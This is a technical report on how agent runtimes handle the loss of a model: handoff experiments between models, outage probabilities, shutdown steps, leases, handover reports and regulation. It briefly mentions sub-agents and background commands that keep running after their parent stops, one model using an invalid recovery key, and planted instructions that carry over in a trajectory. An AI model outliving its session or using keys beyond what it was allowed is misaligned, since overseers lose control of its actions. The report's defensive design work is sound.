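In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can finish another's work. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which asks an agent to fix a real software project and uses tests to check the result. They paired a stronger model with a weaker one from the same family: Claude Opus 4.7 with Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Luna. One model started each task, and the other took over at one of seven points. The earliest was the step by which 5 per cent of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had. The changed files always stayed in place, but the researchers varied what else the second model received. The experiment consisted of 58,000 runs, including those in which one model worked alone.

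The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed, averaged over the seven points. The results for a single model vary between columns because each column includes only tasks that lasted long enough to switch models.

| What the successor received | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full trajectory | 65.6 | 81.0 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Files and a summary by the first model | 66.8 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
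| Files and a summary by the successor | 63.7 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Files only | 60.9 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| *Weaker model alone* | 54.6 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| *Stronger model alone* | 75.8 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 83.7 |

A weaker successor did better with the stronger model's trajectory. Haiku kept about half of Opus's advantage, and Luna kept about four-fifths of Sol's. When the successor had only the files, its pass rate fell by about five points in both families. It also took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as it did with the stronger model's summary, probably because it had to rediscover what that model had already learned.

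A stronger model taking over from a weaker one did better without the record of the weaker model's steps. Sol passed 79.7 per cent of tasks when it saw only Luna's files, but 67.5 per cent when it also read how Luna had produced them. When Opus took over from Haiku, telling it that a different model had done the earlier work raised the pass rate only from 69.3 to 70.5 per cent.

For Opus, it was better to discard Haiku's work altogether. Ganz and colleagues calculated that restarting each task from the beginning would pass 79.2 per cent of them and cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, while continuing with the full trajectory cost $1.61. A coding agent can restart because it can reset the files, but if an agent that books travel restarts, it will still have the flight and hotel it already paid for.

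The June withdrawal removed a model stronger than its recommended replacement, so the first two columns match it most closely. Their results may still be too optimistic, because under the providers' current rules both weaker models can read their stronger partner's reasoning, but Opus 4.8 can't read Fable 5's. The experiment also didn't include a handoff between providers, and it ran each task only once in each configuration.

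The results also depend on the kind of task. In a separate test, the user revealed the requirements one at a time, and Haiku kept only 31 per cent of Opus's advantage because it had to solve the complete problem itself. The old trajectory can't help the fallback model with a requirement that the traveller adds after the handoff, such as "no automatic cars".

### Repeated work and inherited habits

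KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a successor has to repeat in *Handoff Debt*. They had a Qwen model start 75 SWE-bench tasks and interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result and, where a test had failed, after the next edit. This gave 181 stopping points. Three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) each took over from every point four times, with a different kind of information each time, for a total of 2,172 takeovers. The table gives the median number of events (model actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved.

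| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Files and full trajectory | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Files and free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Files and structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

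Information about the earlier work cut the number of events for every successor, by 20 to 59 per cent. It improved success less reliably. The full trajectory produced a statistically significant gain for all three models, but the summaries and notes did so only for Devstral.

The success rates also overstate how well the successors did. At 61 of the 181 stopping points, the first model had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 points where work remained and nothing that used to work was broken, successors given only the files solved between 13.6 and 23.6 per cent of the tasks. Even with the most helpful kind of additional information, they solved only between 23.6 and 28.2 per cent.

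The first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters when it included the full trajectory, compared with about 10,000 for a summary or note. But short notes can leave out evidence, and a successor may rely on them too much. On tasks with work remaining, notes slightly lowered Gemma's success rate. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat everything they received as historical evidence and check it against the files. The equivalent instruction for the travel agent is to look up both bookings before acting.

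A successor also picks up habits from its predecessor's history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents series of related tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and changed the model partway through. In one shopping example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally used short search queries and bought the wrong item. When it inherited the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it wrote more detailed queries and bought the right one. Bad habits also carried over in the shopping tasks. After inheriting the small model's history, the larger model mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the small model did.

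Choi and colleagues then tested whether editing the history helped. The table gives the average percentage of the remaining tasks that the successor completed.

| Handoff | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B to Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 4B to Qwen 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |

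Summarising helped the stronger successors but cut the score of the weaker one, Qwen 4B, by 40 per cent or more. The loss was much smaller in the coding experiment, where a summary worked almost as well as the full trajectory. The difference may be because Qwen 4B is very small and had no edited files to show what its predecessor had done.

The "reasoning removed" column matters most for a withdrawal. Providers of the large closed models don't share the models' raw reasoning, so a handoff from one provider to another always loses it. Losing it may matter less with a more capable fallback model, but the visible conversation may still not contain everything the successor needs.

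### What a withdrawn model can still pass on

A withdrawn model can't summarise its own work. In the coding experiment, losing that summary would have mattered little if the runtime had kept the trajectory. In the Claude pair, a weaker successor scored 66.8 per cent with the first model's summary and 65.6 per cent with the trajectory. In the GPT pair, the weaker successor did slightly worse with the summary than with the trajectory. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

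| What the runtime can pass on | Available after the withdrawal? | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory, without unreadable reasoning | Yes | The fallback model is weaker and the text fits |
| Summary by the withdrawn model | Only if written earlier | The trajectory is too long |
| Summary by the fallback model | Yes, if it can read the trajectory, perhaps in parts | No earlier summary exists, or the fallback model is stronger |
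| Intent log and original instruction only | Yes | The fallback model is clearly stronger |

The pipeline should always give the fallback model the intent log. A coding agent that repeats its predecessor's work mostly wastes time, but a travel-booking agent that does so may buy a second flight. None of the three experiments involved real purchases, so they don't show how often a successor would make this mistake.

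If the trajectory may become too long, the runtime can have the model update a short handoff note with each external effect while it is still available. The structured notes of KC and Budathoki record what changed, what evidence exists, what is uncertain, what to verify and what may need undoing. Code filled in some of the fields from logs, and the model wrote the rest. For the trip, the division might look like this:

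| Field | Travel example | Can code fill it in after the withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Flight and hotel booked, $720 paid | Yes, from the intent log |
| Evidence | Two confirmation numbers | Yes, from the intent log |
| What to verify | Both bookings still exist | Yes, by a fixed rule |
| What may need undoing | The hotel, for $40 | Yes, from the saved compensation |
| What is uncertain | Whether the car rental desk is open on Friday night | No |
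| What remains | Rent a car, then send the email | No, unless the model had saved a plan |

The last two fields are the reason to write the note early.

If the original model returns, switching back to it is a second handoff. Choi and colleagues tested a method for models that take turns. When the stronger model resumes, it receives its own earlier trajectory word for word and a summary of what the weaker model did. This beat passing on the full history in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 18.6 points. A pipeline that switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June could have summarised Opus's turns in this way when it switched back on 1 July.

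### When both providers fail

A fallback model is useless if it goes down along with the main one. Suppose, for illustration, that two providers are each unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.0025 per cent of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that a share *c* of each provider's downtime has a cause that affects both. With *p* as the downtime of one provider, the share of time when both are down is approximately

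*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)².

For *c* = 0.1, this gives 0.0005 + 0.0045² ≈ 0.00052, or about 0.05 per cent.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both providers down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 0.052% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 0.25% | 22 hours |

If a tenth of the downtime is shared, the two providers fail together about twenty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The shared cause might be a cloud region, a routing gateway, an expired payment card, or a rush of customers from one provider to the other. Four chatbots had overlapping problems on 3 September, which shows that providers can be down at the same time, though nobody has established a common cause.

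This calculation applies to outages and is of little use for withdrawals. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, which is 5.2 per cent of a year and ten times the downtime assumed above, and a single government order can cover several models or companies. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends spreading requests for a model across regions and substituting another model if the first is degraded. Only substitution would have helped in June, because AWS had to revoke both Claude models in every region.

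The fallback model also needs enough capacity. Anthropic offers automatic fallback for refusals, and it warns customers who use it to set the second model's rate limits for the volume they expect. After a withdrawal, the second model must handle all of the pipeline's traffic, and other customers may be moving to it too. A customer should therefore arrange the limits in advance and give unfinished tasks priority over new ones.

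### Models on the customer's own machines

An open-weight model that runs on the customer's own machines doesn't depend on a provider's account system, and no provider can switch it off. A government could still forbid its use, and the machines can break down.

*Handoff Debt* used successor models of this kind, with 24 to 31 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large data-centre graphics card. Even with the best information, these models solved only about a quarter of the coding tasks that still needed work. Renting a car is probably easier than repairing a software library, but the developer has to test that.

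OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that OpenAI's open-weight models write their reasoning in their own format, called harmony, and can call tools while reasoning. Discarding this reasoning can make tool calls less reliable, but OpenAI advises against showing it to end users. Because the reasoning is readable, the runtime can pass it to any successor if the open-weight model fails.

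Even a small local model can be useful after a withdrawal. It could use the intent log to write the traveller a message, or summarise a long trajectory for the person who takes over. The team has to keep the model's files and serving software on its own storage and run the model regularly, because a fallback that has not been used for months may not start when needed.

### What the fallback model may do

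The runtime holds the credentials, so a fallback model can use every permission its predecessor had unless the developer prevents it. But the developer granted those permissions after testing a different model, and even closely related models can behave differently. In the retry tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna often used an invalid recovery key that Sol never used.

Tallam's rule for delegation, that authority may shrink but never grow, suits a handoff well. For the trip, the limits might be:

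| Action | Permission for the fallback model |
|---|---|
| Look up bookings and compare cars | Same as before |
| Cancel the flight or hotel | None; the runtime uses the saved compensation if a rule or a person calls for it |
| Rent a refundable car within the approved price | Allowed if the model has passed tests with this tool |
| Make a non-refundable payment or send an email | Only with a person's approval, until the model has passed tests for it |
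| Raise the budget or add a new supplier | None |

The runtime should also check whether existing approvals depended on the old model's judgement. If the traveller approved a particular car at $150, the approval still holds, because it doesn't matter which model places the order. But the runtime should ask again if the traveller told the agent to "pick whatever seems sensible".

Before the fallback model gets permission to spend money, the developer should check that it can do the following with saved conversations from the old model:

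- accept the conversation, including its tool requests, without an error
- recognise that the flight and hotel are already booked
- produce valid requests for every tool it may use
- stay within the budget and ask when information is missing
- ignore instructions hidden in web pages and tool results

These tests apply to one particular model, but Anthropic's automatic fallback for refusals can select the substitute, and the models Anthropic recommends may change. The customer can instead name up to three models. Anthropic suggests doing this for applications that have qualified a specific model.

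Users should be able to see the switch. When Anthropic's apps change models after a block, they show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. A travel-booking agent could tell its user: "The model that booked your flight and hotel is no longer available. Another model is comparing rental cars and will ask you before it books one."

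AWS recommends recording which model handled each call and tracking how often the fallback takes over. The intent log should also name the model behind each action. A successor tends to imitate its predecessor, so a reader may not notice the change from the conversation alone. If a customer later disputes a charge, or the team finds a fault in the fallback model, the team can use the log to identify which bookings to review.

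### Whether to continue at all

Continuing can make sense because a half-finished task can be worse than one that was never started, and its deadlines still apply. The remaining work may also be easy. For example, once the old model has chosen the flight and hotel, a weaker one can probably rent a car for the same dates. In the coding experiment, weaker models that took over with the full trajectory scored 11 to 17 points higher than when they worked alone.

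The case for refusing to switch models is that the fallback model may make a mistake that nobody notices. Haiku failed about a third of the tasks it took over from Opus. A failed software test does no harm by itself, but a booking for the wrong car may be non-refundable. Some users have also chosen a model for legal or privacy reasons, and the runtime must not send their travel details to another company without permission.

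If the provider withdrew a model because outsiders could manipulate it, somebody should check the trajectory for planted instructions before another model reads it, since they would carry over. Anthropic advises customers who remove such text to also remove every thinking block that came after it.

The choice also depends on how soon somebody would notice a failure. Suppose the traveller values the finished trip at $1,000 and the airline's free cancellation period is still running. Finishing then costs $830 in lost refunds and car rental, as worked out earlier, so success is worth $170 more than cancelling now. If the fallback model fails and nobody notices until the period has ended, cancelling costs $420 more than it would have now. With a probability of success *q*, continuing is worthwhile only if

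170*q* > 420(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 0.71. The coding results can't supply a value for *q*, because renting a car is a different kind of work. But if somebody checks the result before the airline's deadline, a failed attempt costs little beyond any charge for the car, and a much less reliable model is good enough. A pipeline should therefore let a fallback model continue with reversible steps if there is time to check them, and refuse to let an untested one take irreversible steps alone.

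## Stopping safely and handing over to people

If no fallback model may continue the task, the runtime has to stop it and hand it to a person. It should first bring the task to a *safe state*, in which nobody has to watch the outside systems to prevent further harm. Halting alone doesn't always achieve this.

### When halting is safe

Safety engineers distinguish *fail-safe* systems, which move to a harmless condition when something fails, from *fail-operational* systems, which keep working because stopping would be dangerous. A train's air brakes are fail-safe because the loss of pressure when a hose bursts applies them. An airliner can't switch off its flight controls in the air, so it carries spare computers to keep them working. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that banks should make fail-safe behaviour a design principle for AI, so that their systems stay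 under control when the infrastructure around them breaks.

The right response for an agent depends on what it was doing when it lost its model:

| Task | If the runtime simply halts | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | The draft stays unfinished | Save it and stop anywhere |
| Changing a shop's database, with 10 of 20 tables done | The shop charges wrong prices | Finish or reverse the change by script |
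| Server maintenance, with the firewall open | Attackers can reach the server | Close the firewall immediately |

Suppose the database change converts prices from dollars to cents, so a $20 shirt is stored as 2000. A program that still reads prices as dollars would charge $2,000 for it, while one that reads them as cents would charge 20 cents for a $20 shirt in a table the agent hasn't converted. The runtime should pause sales, then run a script that either converts the other ten tables or restores the first ten. Finishing is usually easier if customers have placed orders since the change began, because a reversal has to convert those too. The agent should write and test both scripts before it changes the first table. The scripts also need a record of which tables are done, because converting a table twice would turn the $20 shirt into a $2,000 one.

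Closing the firewall takes only one command, but it has to happen at once. This may cut off a technician in the middle of a repair, so the developer should decide in advance whether that is acceptable and have the runtime warn the technician.

A safe state can also expire. In Case A, the traveller's two bookings are safe to leave only until the airline's free cancellation period ends.

### Stopping by crashing

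*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) argues that a program should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. No program can avoid every crash, so it needs recovery code anyway, and a separate clean shutdown adds more code that can fail. Crashing can also be faster. In the paper's informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 seconds to restart after a crash, and neither restart lost important data.

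Crash-only programs have an off switch outside the program, like the power switch of a computer, so it works even if the program is faulty. Their recovery code runs at every start, which gives developers more chances to find its bugs. An early prototype completed 78 per cent more requests when faults occurred than a version that couldn't restart its parts separately.

Candea and Fox limit crash-only design to services inside one data centre that handle many short tasks, most of which the service can safely repeat. An agent's task may run for hours and involve several companies. Killing the runtime doesn't close a firewall the agent opened or cancel a flight it booked, so crash-only design suits the runtime's processes better than the tasks they carry out.

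Like a rollback, the shutdown procedure should log its progress and use steps that are safe to repeat, so that the runtime can restart it after a crash. The runtime should also use the same code to release locks and revoke credentials at the end of every ordinary task, so that the code doesn't run for the first time in an emergency.

Many firms seem to lack even an off switch for their AI models. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), published two days before the June withdrawal, describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The study was about stopping a model that misbehaves, but a bank without a way to stop its agents would also struggle to shut them down after losing a model.

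### The shutdown procedure

The runtime can shut down in eight steps, none of which needs a model:

1. Accept no new tasks, since the runtime can't finish them.
2. Let tool calls in flight finish, up to a time limit. If no reply arrives by then, mark the action "unknown" in the intent log.
3. Cancel scheduled jobs that would start new work, such as an hourly search for cheaper cars.
4. Stop subordinate agents and check that they have stopped.
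5. Release locks, except those that the next step needs.
6. Run any urgent safety action and check that it worked.
7. Revoke temporary credentials, except a narrow one kept for cancelling bookings.
8. Send a report to a person.

The runtime should close the firewall as soon as the model is gone, then check it again at step 6, because a subordinate agent may have reopened it in the meantime. The database script should wait until step 6, because if it ran earlier it could conflict with an agent that is still changing tables. The script also needs its lock and credentials, so the runtime releases the lock only after the script has finished, and revokes credentials last.

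Some scheduled jobs in step 3 are protective and should stay in place, such as one that closes the firewall at six o'clock or cancels the flight just before the airline's deadline. The developer therefore has to label each job as protective or not when the agent creates it.

### Subordinate agents that keep running

Many agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. The travel agent might ask a subordinate to find and book the car. If the subordinate runs on a different model, it can keep working after its parent's model is withdrawn.

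This can happen in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subordinate agent normally runs on its parent's model, but a developer can assign it another. When the parent runs on Fable, the built-in code-search agent runs on Opus for customers who connect directly to Anthropic and on Fable for those who connect through the big cloud platforms. That agent can only read, so it does little harm if its parent disappears. A subordinate with permission to edit files could keep changing them and then report to a parent that can no longer respond.

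OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* shows why the runtime has to stop sub-agents explicitly. In OpenClaw, sub-agents keep running if their parent finishes, yields or times out. An explicit stop cancels the parent's sub-agents and any sub-agents below them, but not commands that an agent deliberately started in the background. If some cancellations fail, OpenClaw reports an error with the number of agents it stopped and the number it didn't.

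Restarting OpenClaw is a poor substitute for an explicit stop, which is final. After a restart, interrupted subordinates can resume automatically once the framework has confirmed their permissions. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that its counts of active agents don't prove whether anything is running. If OpenClaw can't verify that a run still has a live process, it stops counting the run after two hours or more.

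Ordinary programs can also outlive the agent that started them. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's support forum, describes test commands that kept running after the editor had closed, including some that were 19 to 25 hours old. Those commands only wasted processor time, but a script that publishes software or sends invoices would do more damage. The runtime should therefore log every process and agent it starts, and stop each one from outside rather than rely on it to shut itself down. Revoking credentials at step 7 then limits what any missed agent can do.

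### Heartbeats and leases

If the runtime also crashes, as in Case B, nothing carries out the shutdown procedure. Heartbeats and leases provide some protection. A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it runs. A *lease* is a permission or lock that expires unless its holder renews it. Candea and Fox recommend leasing every resource and forbidding leases that never end.

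Suppose the firewall stays open only under a lease of *L* minutes, which the runtime renews every *h* minutes. If the runtime stops, the firewall closes between *L* − *h* and *L* minutes later. With *L* = 10 and *h* = 3, it closes after seven to ten minutes, and the lease survives two consecutive failed renewals. A shorter lease closes the firewall sooner but makes it more likely that a brief network fault will interrupt the maintenance. The firewall, or a separate program beside it, has to enforce the expiry, because a timer inside the runtime would stop when the runtime does.

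The simplest version of this method fails when the model is withdrawn. In Case A the runtime is still running, so it keeps sending heartbeats and renewing the lease even though no model is directing the work. The firewall could stay open for the whole nineteen days. Candea and Fox supplement heartbeats with *progress counters*, which record how much work a component has done, and they prefer to keep these counters outside the component. An agent's runtime should renew a lease only if the model has recently returned a valid decision.

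Cleanup then needs its own leases, because it makes no model calls. Suppose the script that reverses the database change takes 40 minutes, but its lock expires after 15. Another program could take the lock and write prices in cents to a table that the script has just restored to dollars. Credentials can also expire during cleanup.

The runtime can reduce this danger by taking out a separate cleanup lease and renewing it each time the script finishes a table. Before each step, it should check that

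*t* + *d* + *m* < *E*,

where *t* is the current time, *d* is the longest the step can take, *m* is a margin for differences between clocks and *E* is the time at which the lease expires. If the condition fails, the runtime renews the lease first or doesn't start the step.

This check can still fail if the computer freezes after making it. A *fencing token* prevents this. Each new lease gets a higher number, every write includes its lease's number, and the database rejects any number lower than the highest it has seen. A script that resumes after losing its lock then can't overwrite the new holder's work.

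### The handover report

The shutdown ends with a report that lets a person continue the work without reading the whole trajectory. Unlike notes for a successor model, the report has to make sense to someone who may have ten minutes and no knowledge of the pipeline. Ordinary code produces it by filling in a fixed template from the intent log.

For Case A, suppose the agent booked the flight at 21:52 on 12 June and the hotel at 21:55, and the next model call failed at 21:59. The report could read as follows:

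| Field | Contents | Where the code finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trip on 3 July; the traveller's full instruction is attached | Task record |
| Reason for stopping | The model has been unavailable since 21:59, with no known return date | Circuit breaker |
| Done | Flight, $420; hotel, $300; both confirmation numbers | Entries marked "complete" |
| Uncertain | No action has an unknown outcome. The $150 price for the car may be out of date | Entries marked "unknown"; age of saved prices |
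| Pending | Rent a car, then email the traveller a confirmation | Saved plan |
| Deadlines | 13 June, 21:52: free cancellation of the flight ends. 1 July, 18:00: last chance to cancel the hotel for $40 | Log entries |
| Recommended next action | Decide by 20:00 on 13 June whether to keep the trip. To keep it, rent a refundable car for up to $150. To cancel it, cancel the flight first, then the hotel | Fixed rule |

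The rule behind the recommendation finds the first deadline after which cancelling costs more and subtracts a margin. It then prints both options with the cost of cancelling before and after that deadline (here $40 and $460), and the traveller chooses between them. If the agent never saved a plan, the "pending" field should record that, and the reader has to compare the original instruction with what has been done to work out what remains.

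In Case B, the "uncertain" field would contain the important information: "Hotel request sent at 21:55, no reply. Do not book again before checking with the hotel." The recommended action would be to call the hotel and quote the reference from the log.

The report also needs to reach somebody who can act. The runtime should send it to a named person by ordinary email or text message, ask for an acknowledgement, and try a second person if none arrives within, say, an hour. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* lists two common mistakes in emergency planning for agents: letting contact lists go out of date, and storing emergency procedures in systems that depend on the failed agents. A handover report that exists only in the agent's own chat window also depends on the failed agent.

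### Whether people can still do the work

One person can finish one trip by hand, but a firm that has automated a whole department may receive thousands of reports in one evening. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude. Answering them all by hand at three minutes each would take 6,000 hours, or 750 people working eight hours a day. Sorting them at 15 seconds each would take about 63 people. A bank would probably try another model first, but a firm that plans to hand work over to people needs to check in advance that it has enough of them.

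Backlogs also last longer than the withdrawal. Suppose *a* items arrive each day, people can handle *c* of them, and the model is gone for *D* days. The backlog is then (*a* − *c*)*D*. If the returned system can process *r* items a day, clearing the backlog takes

(*a* − *c*)*D* / (*r* − *a*) days.

If a firm receives 120,000 emails a day and its staff can handle only a fifth of them, a nineteen-day withdrawal leaves a backlog of about 1.8 million. A system that can process 150,000 a day would need another two months to clear it, because new emails would keep arriving. The firm should sort the queue by deadline and possible loss, and tell customers early which requests it won't reach.

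Staff may also have forgotten how to do the work, and new employees may never have done it by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that operators lose skills they no longer use, yet have to take over when something unusual happens. A person who takes over from an agent may inherit a half-booked trip, for example, along with the choices the agent has already made.

AWS recommends *runbooks*, step-by-step instructions that people have rehearsed and can follow without the agent's infrastructure. These seem to be rare for this kind of failure. *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, an October 2026 event page from incident.io, which sells incident-management software, describes AI failures as "internal incidents nobody has a runbook for". Someone also has to be responsible for each unfinished request, because a firm that can't say who that is will find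 it hard to hand the request over. Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026) raises the question of who owned unfinished requests during the chatbot outages of 3 September, though Backspace sells telephone services and has an interest in customers reaching a person.

### What regulators require

Most firms can decide how well to prepare, but EU law sets requirements for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a "critical or important" function. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the service its clients receive. It must also document and test its exit plan, identify alternatives, and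 plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires every such contract to have its own exit plan that accounts for long, unforeseen interruptions and the unexpected end of the contract. Before signing, the firm must also assess whether embargoes, sanctions or similar measures could stop a supplier outside the EU from providing the service. A European bank that relied on an American model for a critical function should probably have considered an order like the one in June.

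One of DORA's main protections is that contracts for critical functions must include a transition period, in which the supplier continues the service while the customer moves elsewhere. The June order took effect immediately, and a contract with a European bank would hardly have changed that. An exit plan that relies on the transition period therefore fails when the firm has the least time.

The Commission's regulation requires firms to keep enough knowledge to oversee a supplier, but it doesn't specifically require them to keep people who can do the supplier's work by hand.

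Supervisors have so far concentrated on AI risks other than the loss of a model. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (ESAs, 2026), a July statement by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, confirms that DORA applies to risks from the most advanced models. Its examples are cyberattacks that use AI, but its advice to map dependencies and plan for several systems failing at once would also help a firm that loses its model.

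Britain has a separate regime for suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms at once. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the first four, designated in July, are units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among them, though Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes that a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to include major AI providers. Financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans whether or not a supplier is designated. techUK's *What the Bank of England’s 2026 Letter Means for UK Tech Resilience* (2026) interprets the Bank's priorities as requiring firms to show that their important services can continue when a critical technology supplier fails, and no longer rely only on the supplier's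 assurances.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) comes closest to the problem of unfinished tasks. It raises three questions that Bank staff are still studying: who is liable when AI systems start payments, how firms can trace those payments, and what happens when they fail or need reversing. DORA's exit plans deal with moving a service to a new supplier, not with settling tasks already under way. A bank could therefore have a tested plan to change suppliers in three months and still lack a list of the payments its agents left unfinished on the evening the model was withdrawn.

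## Choosing a response and testing it in advance

After losing its model, the runtime can wait, switch to a fallback model, undo the completed steps, or stop and hand the task to a person. It has to choose with ordinary code, possibly when nobody is watching.

Programs whose decisions are already written down seem to cope well with losing a model. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compared a registry of AI outages with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, where automated programs compete for small trading profits. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, presumably because developers had lost their coding assistants. Programs already running kept trading as usual because they trade too fast to consult a language model.

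### A decision procedure without a model

The procedure needs five inputs: the type of error, the external effects so far, their deadlines, whether they can be reversed, and whether a fallback model has passed tests on this type of task. The runtime can read all five from the error, the intent log and the task's settings.

1. Run any urgent safety action, such as closing the firewall.
2. Let running tool calls finish, and look up every action with an unknown outcome. If a lookup can't settle one, go to step 8.
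3. Classify the loss as a withdrawal if there is a clear sign of one. Otherwise treat it as an outage and start a clock.
4. If the task has had no external effects, save a checkpoint and stop. Any permitted model can restart the task later.
5. Take the earliest deadline in the log, and subtract the time needed for undoing and a safety margin. The result is the decision time.
6. In an outage, wait until the task's waiting limit or the decision time, whichever comes first. In a withdrawal, skip this step.
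7. If a tested fallback model is available, let it continue, and check its work before the decision time.
8. If there is no such model, or it fails, send the handover report.
9. If nobody has answered by the decision time, carry out the task's default action. This may be to cancel everything, to finish by script, or to leave things as they are and alert a second person. The runtime never cancels or resends an action whose outcome is still unknown.

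In Case A, step 5 gives 20:00 on 13 June, the time in the handover report.

### How long the loss will last

The waiting limit in step 6 depends on how likely the model is to return. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 98 per cent of losses are outages and 2 per cent are withdrawals lasting weeks. Suppose also that outages average two hours and follow an exponential distribution, which means that an outage five hours old is as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. If the model has been gone for *t* hours, the probability of a withdrawal is

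*w*(*t*) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × exp(−*t*/2)),

where exp(−*t*/2) is the share of outages that last longer than *t* hours. After 6 hours that share is 5 per cent, and the probability of a withdrawal is about 29 per cent. After 12 hours it is about 89 per cent.

The two-hour average can be checked against Wu's registry, which lists 709 disruptions of between 1 and 24 hours at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026. They total 2,586.5 hours, or about 3.6 hours each. Under the exponential assumption, leaving out disruptions shorter than an hour raises the average by an hour, so the average for all outages would be about 2.6 hours. The probability of a withdrawal would then be 16 per cent after 6 hours and 65 per cent after 12.

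The 2 per cent is a guess, and real outages probably vary more in length than the formula assumes. With an average of 2.6 hours, about two-thirds of outages should last more than an hour, but fewer than a quarter of the registry's 3,085 incidents at these companies met its criteria. Some of the rest failed for reasons other than length, such as not affecting developers. If very long outages are more common than the formula assumes, a long silence is weaker evidence of a withdrawal.

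An explicit notice overrides all of this. Suppose nine in ten withdrawals produce a clear notice, and one outage in 10,000 produces the same notice by mistake. Receiving the notice multiplies the odds of a withdrawal by 9,000, which immediately raises the probability from 2 to 99.5 per cent, an increase that would take 18 hours of silence alone.

In June, the first failed call gave the sign of withdrawal by returning a 404 for a model that had worked a minute earlier. A person who has read the news can also flag a withdrawal by hand. A notice that reports a technical fault lowers the probability of a withdrawal, but the runtime should still not wait past the decision time, because such notices can be wrong about when service will return.

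### What each response costs in Case A

Suppose again that the traveller values the finished trip at $1,000. Finishing costs $870 in total, so the traveller ends up $130 better off. Cancelling before the airline's deadline leaves them $40 worse off, which is $170 worse than finishing. Cancelling after the deadline is $590 worse than finishing, because the airline also keeps the $420 fare.

The success rates and the value of people's time in this table are invented too.

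| Response | Assumptions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a tested fallback | It succeeds 90% of the time; code detects a failure and cancels the trip in time | 0.1 × $170 = $17 |
| Hand over | The traveller answers in time with 80% probability and spends $30 worth of time; otherwise the runtime cancels | 0.8 × $30 + 0.2 × $170 = $58 |
| Undo at once | Both cancellations work | $170 |
| Switch to an untested fallback | It succeeds half the time; nobody notices a failure until after the deadline | 0.5 × $590 = $295 |
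| Wait until 20:00, then cancel | Each hour of silence costs $5, because the traveller may make plans that depend on the trip | $15 after an unexplained error; $280 after a withdrawal |

The runtime can also wait for a while and then switch to another response. Another hour of waiting costs $5, but if the model returns in that hour, the runtime avoids the cost of the next-best response. The last two columns give the expected saving.

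| Hours since the failure | Chance of a withdrawal | Chance that the model returns within the hour | Saving if a tested fallback is available | Saving if the runtime can only hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 39% | $6.60 | $22 |
| 3 | 8% | 36% | $6.10 | $21 |
| 6 | 29% | 28% | $4.70 | $16 |
| 9 | 65% | 14% | $2.40 | $8 |
| 12 | 89% | 4% | $0.70 | $2.50 |

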